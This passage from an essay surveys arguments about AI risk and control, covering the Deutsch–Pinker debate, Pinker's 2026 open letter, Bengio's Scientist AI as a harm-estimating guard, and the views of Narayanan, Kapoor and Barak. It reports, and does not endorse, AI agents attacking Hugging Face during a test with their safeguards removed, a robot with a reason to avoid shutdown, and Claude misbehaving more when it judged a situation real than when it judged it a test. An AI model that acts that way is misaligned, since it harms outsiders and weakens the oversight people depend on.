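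Pinker again argued that specialised machines are more efficient, and asked whether anyone really hoped ChatGPT would eventually drive. Deutsch gave the example of his washing machine. Fifty years earlier, he said, it would have used a custom circuit that could do nothing else, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers now program one instead. Pinker replied that you wouldn't want to play video games on a washing machine.

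Both were partly right. Most commercial agents use the same few general models for many jobs, as Deutsch's example would suggest, and give them specialised tools for each. Pinker's argument from efficiency left out the cost of building every gadget separately.

Deutsch and Pinker also disagreed about obedience. Deutsch thought a creative machine could not be obedient, because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Someone looking for a new source of electricity in 1900 would hardly have thought of uranium. He argued that a machine has to be free to consider anything, including changing its values. Pinker asked why a machine that needed no limits on its knowledge would also need none on its goals, since a program could search for a new cure without craving freedom.

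Pinker had the stronger argument about whether machines would crave freedom. But the coffee robot shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without wanting freedom, and he did not address that case.

Walker then asked about incompetent people and companies that cut corners to get ahead. Pinker answered that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people, who are subject to the ordinary constraints of any institution, and that a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from such an institution, which had lawyers, managers and a security team.

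He also said that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, because safety is mostly part of the product itself. Nobody employs one team to make a bicycle tyre hold air and another to stop it from blowing out. His exception was the airbag, which engineers add only for safety. The safeguards that OpenAI left off in the July test were closer to airbags, because the company could remove the classifiers and monitors and still have a very capable agent.

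### What Pinker conceded in 2026

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and replied in writing with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), whose summary line grants that "the dangers of AI are real" but warns that doomerism may be counterproductive.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying The Decoder's account of the letter in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reported that Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He still thought the paperclip story confused intelligence with a wish to dominate. The dangers he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without adequate constraints, and he wanted careful safety engineering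 with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

This considerably revises his 2015 view that engineers could be trusted to add safeguards because it was common sense. Since he now calls for independent oversight, he presumably no longer thinks common sense is enough. He kept his explanation of why machines would have no drive for dominance, which is compatible with calling for oversight because an agent without proper constraints can do harm even without that drive.

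Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which accuses Pinker of having doubted at each stage that language models would get much better. In 2022, one of the blunders under discussion was that GPT-3 could not reliably add a third trophy to two on a table, a problem that later models solved easily. In 2023, Pinker noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

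Alexander also attacked the idea of gadgets. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. Models that improve at one thing therefore tend to improve at the others, which one would not expect if they were collections of separate gadgets. This doesn't prove that AI will overtake people at everything, and Alexander accepts that it will stay uneven for a while. Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a longer essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

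### Bengio's machine that only answers questions

In 2019 Bengio's position was between Russell's and LeCun's. He was hopeful about the technology but worried about careless people. He concluded from ChatGPT that human-level AI could be much closer than he had thought, and in 2023 he signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that the danger comes from companies' race to build agents, and proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions. That June he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to build it.

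This is tool AI, much as Karnofsky described it in 2012. It faces Gwern's objection that customers who can buy an agent may not want a machine that only gives answers. Bengio has a partial reply, because he also wants to use the Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit. A company could keep its agent and buy the guard too. But if the limit is one in a million, the guard has to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk in situations where nobody has seen the harm happen.

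Pinker preferred AI tools because he thought agents were unnecessary. Bengio also wants a tool, but his reason is that companies are building agents anyway.

### Poor control as bad business

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, updated the argument about safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't deny that companies will build agents, but they argue that an agent its owner can't control will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Businesses therefore have their own reasons to keep AI under control, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation should strengthen those reasons. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of people's work.

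Pinker and LeCun had relied on engineers' good sense. This argument depends only on customers noticing when things go wrong, and it works in some industries. Cruise lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California after one of its robot taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a little over a year later, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

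Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the paperclip story by arguing that an AI would have to prove itself on less important work before anyone put it in charge of something important. They say a system that took instructions so literally would fail at that earlier work. This is sensible, but it assumes that an agent behaves the same way when the stakes rise. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more often when it judged the situation to be real than when it judged that it was being tested.

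The July attack exposes a different gap in the argument. OpenAI's agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, so no buyer could reject them. The damage also fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Markets deal badly with harm to outsiders, as when a factory pollutes the water of people downstream. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the argument, since the company gave up a product it couldn't keep within limits. It would seriously weaken the argument if companies kept losing control of their agents and customers kept buying them.

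### Where the intelligence sits

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered a successor to the claim that tools would be enough. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't insist that a person be involved at every step, but he argues that tools and agents will specialise. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict existing text. He compared such a model to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that makes it useful as a chatbot, and estimated that the large model accounted for 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5.

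Etzioni had separated intelligence from autonomy on logical grounds, but Barak's claim is about engineering, and researchers can check it by looking at how developers divide computing between stages of training. Barak's figure of 99.9% means that training to predict text uses 999 times as much computing as everything after it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its earlier training, which would put the share near 50%. That is one company's account of one model, and much of the reinforcement learning went into reasoning rather than acting. But if other developers do the same, Barak's figure describes the AI of 2022 better than it describes the agents that followed.

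Even if Barak is right about the forklift, it is not obvious how reassuring that is. He and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that people equipped with powerful tools could hold their own against agents that pursue long-term goals, because the tools would be about as intelligent as the agents. That depends on people having time to use the tools. Many people can afford an adapter that costs a thousandth as much as the underlying model, and Auto-GPT was free. Barak's hope would prove wrong if, in adversarial work such as defending a computer network, agents regularly beat people who had the same models as tools and enough time to consult them.
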